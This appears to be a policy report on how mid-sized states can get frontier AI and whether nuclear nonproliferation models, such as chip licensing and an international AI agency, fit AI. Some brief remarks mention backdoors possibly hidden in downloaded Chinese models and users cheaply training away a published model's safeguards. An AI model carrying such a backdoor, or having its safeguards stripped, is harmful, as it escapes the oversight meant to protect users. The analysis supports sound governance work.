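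### Leicht's estimate for an allied frontier model

A group of countries might be able to afford frontier AI development even if South Korea cannot afford it alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argued that mid-sized economies could not overcome the American lead through national efforts and should work together. In 2026, after the US order against Anthropic, Anton Leicht estimated that a project able to compete would cost about $500 billion over four years. His ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.

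Leicht calls his figures educated guesses, but they are at least consistent with other estimates. He thinks the project would need around 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. If 35,000 of them fill a 100-megawatt data centre, as Just Security assumed for the Gulf, 3 million would need 8.6 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $325 billion, leaving $175 billion for electricity, staff, data and replacement chips.

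These countries could afford $125 billion a year, but that would be less than a fifth of the capital spending that Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects for five American technology companies in 2026. Those companies also build data centres for many other purposes.

Leicht nevertheless thinks the project probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no clear way to earn the money back, so governments would need to treat it as a security purchase, like a warplane. He estimates that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost. Britain, Japan and South Korea might also prefer to make their own deals with Washington.

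American opposition would be a further obstacle. The project would need Nvidia's chips and, at least at the start, American coding assistants, and the US government could block both. It could also impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. The members could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips in return, but every member would have to withstand separate pressure from the United States.

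*The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, praises his honesty about the cost but warns that his essay could become a case for doing nothing. According to the reply, Leicht regards anything less ambitious as self-deception. That view is fair if the aim is independence from the United States, but a smaller project can still be useful as insurance, and Leicht himself recommends some domestic capability below the frontier.

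### The Cohere merger and Europe's gigafactories

Actual cooperation is much smaller in scale. On 16 September 2026, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement that reportedly values the combined company at $20 billion (Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to Soltys (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*.

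The deal brings Cohere mainly money, computing power and German customers, rather than a second team of model builders. Aleph Alpha had already stopped building frontier models and moved to software that helps organisations integrate AI, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). Schwarz Group, the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, plans to invest €500 million and supply computing power through its cloud business. A consortium backed by the Canadian government may add $3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026). Even with both investments, the company would have less than 1 per cent of the budget in Leicht's plan. The merger still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed the agreement.

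The European Union is pooling money for data centres instead of a model. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large sites for training AI. It hopes to raise over €10 billion in public funds and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But governments had committed only about €1 billion when the bidding opened, and the chips will be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

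If all the money arrives, it will total about $34 billion, slightly less than the estimated cost of a single one-gigawatt data centre. Dividing it among seven sites makes political sense because more countries get one, but it makes a very large training run harder. Woodward and Rogoyski add that European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. The sites could still help developers such as Mistral, which needs more computing power than it has. On 2 December, Mistral and the Dutch company ASML agreed to work together to secure computing power for advanced European models.

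### Strategies for importing states

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), by the London think tank Chatham House, describes four approaches. A state can *specialise* in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's machines. It can *align* with the United States or China in return for access and investment, as the UAE did in its chip deal. It can *share* costs and bargaining power with other countries, as EU members do. Or it can *hedge* by combining several foreign suppliers with some domestic technology, which is Japan's approach.

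Each strategy has a weakness. Nobody knows which parts of the supply chain will matter in ten years. An aligned state suffers if its patron's priorities change. Large groups are slow to agree. Hedging takes skilled staff and may make every supplier's government suspicious. Chatham House therefore recommends that aligned states put guarantees of access in writing and that hedging states require compatible systems from their suppliers.

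Chatham House published its paper in February 2026, before the US order in June cut off allies along with everyone else and made alignment look riskier. States also combine the approaches. The UAE is closely aligned with Washington, but it trains its own models and has invested in a data centre for Mistral. Singapore develops SEA-LION, although an official of its Economic Development Board said in November that the country was not a suitable place to build frontier models. Singapore instead invites foreign AI companies to test their products there.

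Woodward and Rogoyski list what a state with little AI of its own would need. They put the cost of adapted national models and domestic machines to run them at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost of independent testing and a supply of trained staff at tens of millions a year. The state would also need legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems, which mostly require laws and institutions.

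A medium-sized country can afford most of this, but running the models could cost more than the list suggests. A large civil service that used AI agents heavily could need about $200 million worth of rented chips every year.

The rest of their plan prepares for a loss of access. It calls for important organisations to have at least two suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, and to keep an open-weight model stored domestically and practise switching to it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a poor state spend on basic cyber security before training any model, because most attacks still exploit simple weaknesses.

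A group of British companies is using the country's Isambard-AI supercomputer to build an open-weight national model. The machine uses about 5 megawatts, far too little to compete with the leading AI developers. The government also tests foreign models through its AI Security Institute.

### The dispute over training a national model

*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the strongest case for training national models. Its author worked on a British government taskforce that rejected a "BritGPT" as a poor use of public money, but now worries that such judgements are short-sighted. The author accepts that a country should buy American frontier AI when it can, but wants state-backed laboratories to build a fallback that is better than the best open models.

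The essay focuses on areas where a small difference in capability can decide the outcome, such as national security and markets that one company tends to dominate. It argues that states cannot count on closed American models in these areas, because Washington can restrict access to them, or on a continued supply of open models. Alibaba has kept its two latest Qwen models closed, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark, partly for safety reasons. A Chinese model might also contain a backdoor that current methods cannot reliably find. A good national model would give the state a fallback in a crisis and more leverage in price negotiations.

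The essay's main example is steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building a steelworks because the country had no iron ore and little capital. South Korea built it anyway, and by 1981 the Bank was calling the company, POSCO, the world's most efficient steel producer. On this view, a country can create an advantage in an industry by investing in it.

The comparison with steel makes building a national model look more promising than it is. POSCO could buy mature technology and learn from Japanese steelmakers. A steel mill also stays useful for decades, whereas the cost of training a frontier model rises severalfold every few years. Even in steel, some countries' projects failed. Nigeria began building the Ajaokuta steelworks around 1980, and it has produced almost no steel.

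Leicht sets out the case for building frontier models, though he doubts anyone will act on it. The leading companies use their best models to build the next ones, so a lead of a few months could keep growing. If it does, every cheaper strategy depends on the United States continuing to sell access or on followers staying close.

For ordinary planning, however, Leicht still prefers import deals, because he considers model building a low-margin business in which the winner takes nearly everything. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that importing states can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Brookings also doubts that scattered national projects in the low billions of dollars will change much, and favors concentrating on regulated and critical uses where control matters more than cost.

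Both sides would import the best American models and keep a weaker fallback at home. They disagree about whether the state should train the fallback itself or can download one. The answer depends on how long companies will keep publishing good open models and how much a country learns by training its own.

Current evidence favours downloading a model over building one. Apertus and Sarvam's model were 16 or 17 months behind the frontier at release, whereas the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was about three months behind. Even a state that does not trust Chinese weights could download an American model that was about six months behind.

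The case for training a national model therefore depends mostly on what the staff learn. Motif's result suggests that a small team can learn quickly, and South Korea's frontier programme will test whether such teams can match the best open models when they have more chips. A country without South Korea's engineers and chip industry would find it much harder to match those models, and would probably benefit more from adapting a downloaded model.

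## The nuclear nonproliferation bargain and proposals to copy it for AI

Producer states have so far controlled the spread of AI through separate decisions, such as a chip licence for Qatar or a letter to Anthropic. Several researchers instead want a standing system in which importing states would get chips or models in return for accepting rules and inspections. The idea comes from the nuclear nonproliferation regime, a combination of treaties, inspections, export rules and alliances. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud writes in *Asterisk* that sixty years later only nine countries had nuclear weapons.

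### How the nuclear regime works

The first American plan, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the view that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which other countries would get civilian nuclear technology and training if they accepted oversight and limits on weapons work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened four years later to promote civilian uses and check that nobody diverted the technology to military ones. But reactors and trained physicists are also useful to a weapons programme, and Hatz and a co-author conclude that Atoms for Peace sped up proliferation in some cases.

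The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 put the exchange into law. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other countries make them. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. They keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear-weapon states agree to negotiate disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. Members may supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to produce it, to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. Any member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

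Nuclear safeguards work much like an audit. Each facility lists its nuclear material by type, amount and location, and inspectors check the list against what they find. IAEA analysts also compare a government's declarations with trade data, news reports and scientific papers, and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). But the basic agreement lets governments choose which sites to declare, which is a weakness. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War, and Romania and North Korea secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it applies only to states that volunteer for it.

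Nuclear exporters tightened their own rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. They agreed on a "trigger list" of items that would require safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, and in 2008 the group exempted India from them. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan got around export controls for years with a smuggling network.

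An older model for such groups was COCOM, a committee the United States and its allies used from 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. A member generally needed unanimous approval to sell a restricted item, so any one government could block a sale. COCOM closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, includes Russia and leaves each member to decide on its own exports. Similar groups cover missiles and the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons.

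Export controls and inspections make it harder for a state to get a bomb, and alliances can reduce its need for one. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. Ukraine's experience shows that promises weaker than a defense commitment can fail. It handed over the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for economic help and security assurances from countries including Russia, which invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

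States that persist can face sanctions or military force. UN sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea had mixed results, though Robichaud thinks the threat of sanctions deterred other states. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian enrichment sites in 2025. Inspection does not protect a programme from attack, since many of the targets in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

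The effects of these measures are hard to separate because most countries faced several at once. Robichaud gives most weight to a shared norm against acquiring the bomb, and stresses that nearly all governments decided they were better off without one. Spaniel calculates that over five times as many states could build nuclear weapons as have done so, and credits negotiated concessions for the difference. On either account, controls on supply were only part of the reason most states never built the bomb, and a system that copied only the export controls would leave out much of what made the nuclear regime work.

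### Did nuclear assistance lead to weapons?

Atoms for Peace rested on the assumption that suppliers could share civilian nuclear technology without spreading the ability to build weapons. Two political scientists tested that assumption with historical data, and their results are the closest available evidence on whether AI partnerships will spread dangerous capabilities.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found 12 recipients of what he calls sensitive assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that can produce such material. France, for example, built Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israelis watch French tests. In 1958 Israel had only a small research reactor, but by 1967 it had a bomb. Some recipients later helped other states. The Soviet Union helped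 China, which helped Pakistan, which helped Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Kroenig then applied a hazard model to data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. The model estimates how much a factor changes the chance that a state without the bomb will get it in a given year. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, recipients of sensitive aid were about eight times as likely as other states to acquire the bomb. The figure was about four among the 18 states with weapons programmes, and more than 13 when he compared recipients with otherwise similar countries.

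These numbers are imprecise because they depend on very few cases. Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 28 times for the main estimate. Six of the nine states that acquired the bomb by 2000 had received no sensitive aid by his definition, and eight of the 12 recipients are not known to have built one. Egypt also does not fit his argument well. He presents it as a country that failed because suppliers turned it away, but his own list of recipients includes it, for French help with plutonium in 1980.

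Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that badly wants a bomb will look harder for help. Kroenig matched countries on factors such as income, industry and rivalries, none of which directly measures how much a leader wants nuclear weapons. The estimate for states that already had weapons programmes is therefore probably the most useful, and it still shows a sizeable effect. A country's own industry mattered even more. States that made their own steel and had substantial electricity generation were about 31 times as likely to get the bomb as similar states without that capacity.

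In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful aid were more likely both to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially when they faced security threats. This was true even of aid that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, which Kroenig had deliberately left out of his definition.

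Fuhrmann's result was controversial, and Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to him in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2010). The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes increase a country's technical ability, but they also attract the attention of intelligence agencies and give the country more to lose from sanctions. The case that sensitive aid leads to weapons is therefore considerably stronger than the case that all civilian cooperation does.

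Suppliers often gave nuclear aid despite knowing the danger. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* finds that states gave sensitive aid when it would constrain an enemy and pose little threat to themselves. Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* describes civilian aid as a way to win over allies, limit adversaries' influence and secure oil. The American chip deals with the Gulf follow this pattern closely, since Washington rewarded the United Arab Emirates for investment and for support in the war with Iran.

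If the nuclear findings carry over to AI, the kind of help a state receives should matter a great deal. Model weights, chips that the recipient operates and experience with large training runs are the nearest equivalents to an enrichment plant, because the recipient can keep them and use them for other purposes. Hosted access is more like selling reactor fuel and taking the spent fuel back. The comparison is loose, though, because a dozen nuclear cases are weak evidence about AI.

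### Three proposals for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the most restrictive of the well-known plans. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's AI chief. Much of the paper is about deterrence between the great powers through threats to sabotage each other's AI projects. Its nonproliferation chapter is about "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

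*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with good records could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and governments would verify the disposal of old ones. Chips could also check their own location by measuring signal delays, and stop working if someone took them to the wrong country or their authorisation ran out.

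The plan would protect model weights from terrorists and insiders, but it describes keeping them from a superpower as implausible. It also proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. Importing states would get little in return beyond permission to buy chips. The plan has no membership and creates no new agency, and exporting governments would do most of the checking.

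In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an arrangement much closer to the nuclear treaty, with two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier training, monitor whether members followed them, and help share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to states the agency had found compliant. A state that failed could regain access by meeting the standards.

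The agency would begin with light checks, such as comparing companies' publications with their promises. Later it might monitor chips remotely and inspect randomly chosen ones for tampering. Belfield argues that exclusion would hurt a state because chips go out of date too fast for it to rely on a stockpile. The agreement would need the active support of only five chip-producing economies: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks China would probably be outside it.

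*Chips for Peace*, a proposal by former OpenAI employee Cullen O'Keefe (2024), offers importing states the most. Members would regulate dangerous frontier models at home, share the benefits of safe ones, and keep high-risk AI from non-members. The benefits could include subsidised access to models, computing power for running them, help with local adaptation, or cash, and recipients would have a leading part in designing these benefits. O'Keefe warns against benefits that a state could keep after breaking the agreement, such as chips and weights. His warning fits Kroenig's findings, but following it would leave members dependent on their suppliers.

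| Arrangement | What an importing state must do | Who checks | What it loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty | Give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards | The IAEA | Most legal nuclear trade |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Account for its chips and prevent smuggling | Mainly exporting governments | Future chip shipments |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Regulate frontier training to common standards and track its chips | An International AI Agency | Large quantities of the newest chips |
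| Chips for Peace | Regulate frontier AI and help keep high-risk AI from non-members | Agency experts, other members and the intelligence services of powerful states | Frontier chips, models and shared benefits |

No government has adopted any of these plans. O'Keefe suggests starting with a new version of COCOM, because the United States and its allies already coordinate some chip controls. The AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers came closest to a general system, but the United States cancelled them before they took effect. In the deals that replaced them, it uses the same leverage mainly to win investment and keep chips from China.

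### Where the comparison with nuclear technology breaks down

Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. Advanced chips come from fewer suppliers than nuclear-related goods do. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and performance on standard tests.

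AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are not equivalent to uranium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can get more out of weaker hardware. Despite the smuggling, China is still short of chips.

Which side is right depends on whether the controls have to stop states from training advanced models or from running them. Chip controls are a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, but one copy of Kimi K3 runs on 16 chips, and no realistic control could keep that few from a determined government. A bomb, by contrast, always needs kilograms of fissile material.

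Another difficulty is separating civilian from military use. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. By contrast, they say, reprocessing plutonium and enriching uranium to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. The nuclear line is less sharp than this suggests, because France reprocesses reactor fuel commercially and the treaty lets members enrich uranium. Robichaud notes that a state can legally come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon. Still, inspectors can measure how highly uranium is enriched, and there is no comparable measurement for a model.

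Hatz and a co-author suggest basing limits on dangerous capabilities. Under what they call if-then commitments, a developer could continue its work until tests found a capability that everyone had agreed in advance would trigger precautions. The proposed ban on publishing virologist-level models is a rule of this kind. The ban would require governments to agree on the tests and on how to read the results. Such agreement can be difficult even within one country. In June the US government and Anthropic could not agree on how dangerous a single jailbreak was.

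Large AI projects are easy to find. Belfield expects that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Satellites can detect a site of that size, but not what its chips are doing. One proposed remedy is to send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, because a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. O'Keefe warns that nobody knows how well such methods would withstand a well-resourced cheat, and they would be little use for finding a small cluster that runs a copied model.

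The nuclear comparison is weakest on copying. A state that gives away a reactor has to ship heavy equipment, which intelligence agencies may notice, and each new bomb needs more material. A published model costs almost nothing to duplicate, and Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply train away its safeguards. Belfield answers that inspectors should concentrate on training, which requires a physical data centre even if the finished model is intangible.

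That works only if the rules cover everyone who can train such a model. In the version Belfield considers most likely, China is outside the agency, and Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. A state that refused to join could therefore download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day and run it on chips it already had. Hendrycks and colleagues want an agreement that limits open-weight releases, and they argue that Beijing has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, just as Washington and Moscow wanted fissile material secured. China's proposed export controls suggest some interest in restricting its best models, but through its own licences rather than an international body.

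Private ownership may be less of a problem than critics suppose. Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to look for loopholes. O'Keefe argues instead that governments will regulate companies more willingly than themselves. Anthropic's compliance within hours in June supports him. His plan would be harder to sustain if governments began training frontier models for their own armies, or leniently regulated companies they regarded as national champions.

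### What importing states would give up

Most countries gave up little they wanted when they renounced nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that AI is different because it is useful in almost every field and its value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude bomb changes a country's position in the world. A government therefore has a reason to keep seeking better AI and no obvious point at which to stop.

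This objection applies less to Belfield and O'Keefe's proposal than to a real ban, because they ask members to regulate the most dangerous models, not to give up AI. Most importing states cannot afford to train a frontier model, so supervising such training would affect them little for now. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to object most, because they buy many chips and lack an effective system for regulating frontier AI. A limit on open weights would affect many more countries, because most of them can run a strong model without fear of losing access only if they can download it.

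The proposals are also vague about what states would get in return. American allies gave up the bomb partly because Washington promised to defend them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a promise of dependable access. CNAS recommended a milder version in July 2025, when it urged the US government to support useful AI applications abroad so that fewer countries would want their own frontier compute. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain powerful members from acting unilaterally, but neither he nor Belfield explains how to stop Washington from cutting off a member that has followed all the rules. After June 2026, importing states would have good reason to ask for an explanation before they let inspectors in.

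### What AI governance could still borrow

Critics of the nuclear model mostly want a different kind of rule. AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications, which help countries use a widely available technology safely. Klyman and Piliero would restrict behaviour instead of possession. They cite a Cold War agreement that limited dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships but not the ships themselves, and suggest states could notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs.

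Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. The Baruch Plan is mainly a warning about proposals that lock in one country's lead. One work in the review argues that the Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China have no such understanding about AI. The lack of one is a serious problem for any plan that needs China to limit open-weight models.

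Critics think governments disagree too much about AI's risks to create an international agency. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence about those risks, and that an agency can grow slowly. The IAEA began with safeguards for research reactors and small power plants, and did not have its model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s. But an AI agency may not have that much time. Open models have recently needed only months to match the best closed ones, so an agency that took 13 years to develop its inspections, as the IAEA did, would spend those years trying to control models that anyone could download.

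Some of the IAEA's methods need no treaty. Krawec examined 24 IAEA methods and discusses three in detail. Independent researchers could soon build a public database of model releases, chip shipments and incidents, like the one IAEA analysts use. Developers could report more about their compute and outside audits, although this depends on their goodwill. A confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre would be the most useful for an arrangement like the Secure Chips Agreement, but Krawec rates it the least feasible of the three because no international body has the power to demand one. An exporting government could require an inventory from individual buyers as a condition of a chip licence, much as the United States already monitors the use of the chips it allows into Qatar.

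## How long supply controls delay a determined state

The cost of building an AI model with a given capability falls every year, whereas a nuclear bomb needs as much enriched uranium or plutonium today as it did decades ago. A state that keeps trying to acquire advanced AI will therefore usually succeed eventually, and supply controls mostly determine when. How long this takes is still an open question, one of about 400 that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as needing research. A simple formula gives a rough answer.

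### A formula for the delay

Suppose a capability costs C to build today, a state can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the capability costs C ÷ g^t. The state can afford it once that equals B, which happens when:

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)

Take a C of $1 billion, near the low end of what it would cost to rent all the compute behind a model trained with 10^26 operations, including experiments. Let B be $50 million. If the compute needed halves every eight months, g is about 2.8:

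t = ln(20) ÷ ln(2.8) ≈ 3.00 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 2.9 years

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of cost, even a large increase in cost adds little delay. If smugglers' mark-ups double what a state pays for compute, the delay grows by only one halving time, or eight months. To add a full year, a control must make the capability 2.8 times as expensive.

The formula assumes that the state already has the staff and data it needs and can use every new method as soon as someone invents it. Leading developers keep many methods secret, so the real delay could be longer. C and B must also cover the same expenses. If the $1 billion paid only for the final training run, but the $50 million also had to cover experiments, the delay would be more than four years.

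Improvements in hardware can shorten the delay. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Adding this to the savings from better methods raises g to about 4 and cuts the delay to 2.2 years. A state under export controls may not get this benefit, because it cannot buy the newest chips at the market price.

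### Newer estimates of how fast training costs fall

The eight-month figure is an older Epoch AI estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes it alongside two others, of about threefold and fourfold a year. More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. It counts all stages of training, whereas many earlier estimates covered only the first stage.

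Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimated how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach a given score fell between 2023 and 2025. The average fall was 16-fold a year by one method and nearly 60-fold by another, but results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. This measure suits an importing state because it includes what followers gain by training on the leaders' outputs. A critic pointed out that newer models may be better tuned to the tests and often do more computing when they answer. Scher expects a fall of about 20-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

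| Yearly fall in training cost | Basis | Delay if C is 20 times B |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 4.3 years |
| 2.8-fold | Halving every eight months | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.3 years |
| 20-fold | Scher's expectation | 1 year |
| 60-fold | Scher's higher average | 9 months |

The bottom rows may be less reliable for a state with a small budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes in model design and training that save more compute in larger training runs. That result is an extrapolation from very small models. One to three years seems a reasonable range for this example, but the evidence is too uncertain to support planning around a precise date.

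### Why the price of running a model is a different number

By most estimates, the price of using AI has fallen even faster than the cost of training it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that suppliers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

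13 is the wrong value of g for a state that trains its own model. The price of an answer covers a little chip time and the supplier's profit, or less than the full cost if the supplier sells at a loss. OpenAI could sell Luna so cheaply only after years of spending on research and earlier models. A state starting from nothing has to pay for training before it gets its first answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware from falling prices, and estimated that the remaining efficiency gain was about threefold a year.

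The 13-fold figure is more useful for a state that buys access or runs someone else's model. A ministry that could afford only a twentieth of a service's current price would have to wait about 14 months. That estimate is optimistic for some kinds of work. Zhu (2026) finds in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because newer models use so many more tokens to reason. A buyer who always wants the current capability may therefore save nothing, even though the price of last year's capability falls very quickly.

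### The fastest open route sets the delay

A state that can get a capability in several ways will normally take the quickest:

delay = the shortest of the delays on all open routes

A state that wanted the cyber capability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 could, about five months after that model's release, download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed comparably on simulated networks. If training its own model would have taken the state one to three years, a chip control that added another year to the training would not have delayed its access to the capability. Persuading Moonshot to withhold Kimi's weights would have delayed access, but only until the state could obtain the capability by the next-fastest route.

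The delays below are rough estimates. For hosted and downloaded models, they measure how far the state lags behind the best closed models on sale.

| Route | Delay | Level reached | Who can block it | What a later block can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | None, or a few months for restricted models | Using a model | The supplier or its government | All access, within hours |
| Download | Three to four months, or up to seven in cybersecurity | Running or adapting a copy | The developer or its government, before publication | Nothing already downloaded |
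| Theft of weights | Unknown | Running or adapting a copy | The developer's security staff | Almost nothing |
| Distillation of a closed model | Unknown, probably months | Adapting a copy | The supplier, by closing accounts | Further answers, but not those already collected |
| Rented chips | One to three years in the example above, much less for adapting a model | Adapting a copy or training a model | The cloud company or the government that controls chip exports | The rest of a run, but not weights already copied home |
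| Chips bought through a government deal | About two years to get a data centre working, plus training time | Any level, depending on the number of chips | The exporting government | New chips, but not usually those already installed |
| Hired or newly trained experts | Months to hire, four or five years for a doctorate | Training a model, if there are chips | Employers and the experts' home governments | Very little of what people have learned |

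A strict chip control can slow a state whether it runs a stolen model, runs a downloaded one or trains a new one, because all three take chips. Controls aimed at others can also delay states that import models. If Moonshot lost its rented chips, a state waiting for Moonshot's next model would wait longer, even if no American rule applied to that state.

Reversibility matters because governments may not know in advance which capabilities will be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classifies the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It rates failures of chip monitoring as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of more efficient training methods as almost impossible to reverse. On that reasoning, a producer state can be fairly generous with hosted access, which it can later withdraw,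 but should be much more careful about releasing weights.

### Having a capability and having it at scale

A state that gets the weights of a strong model but few chips can use the model only on a small scale. With 160 Nvidia H200 chips, for example, it could run ten copies of Kimi K3. OpenAI had more than 10,000 times that much compute at the end of 2025.

How much that difference matters depends on the use. One copy of a model might be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers, but a state that wants to attack thousands of networks at once or speed up its own AI research needs many copies working in parallel. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running on cheap models. The states with the most chips will be able to run most of them.

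Limits on scale also weaken more slowly than limits on capability, because the leaders keep adding hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A state whose chips stayed the same would have lost more than three-quarters of its share of that capacity, though better models would still have let it do more with those chips.

The distinction is imperfect because many models give better answers when they spend longer on a problem, so a state with few chips could use them all on one important question instead of many ordinary ones. A given capability also needs less hardware over time. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were at most about a year behind the frontier. A chip control that limits how much a state can use a capability today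 may therefore not limit its use of that capability a few years later.

### What defenders gain from a delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Software companies can fix flaws, hospitals can update old systems, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers. Toner supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer but thinks that trying to block a given capability indefinitely would be intrusive and ineffective.

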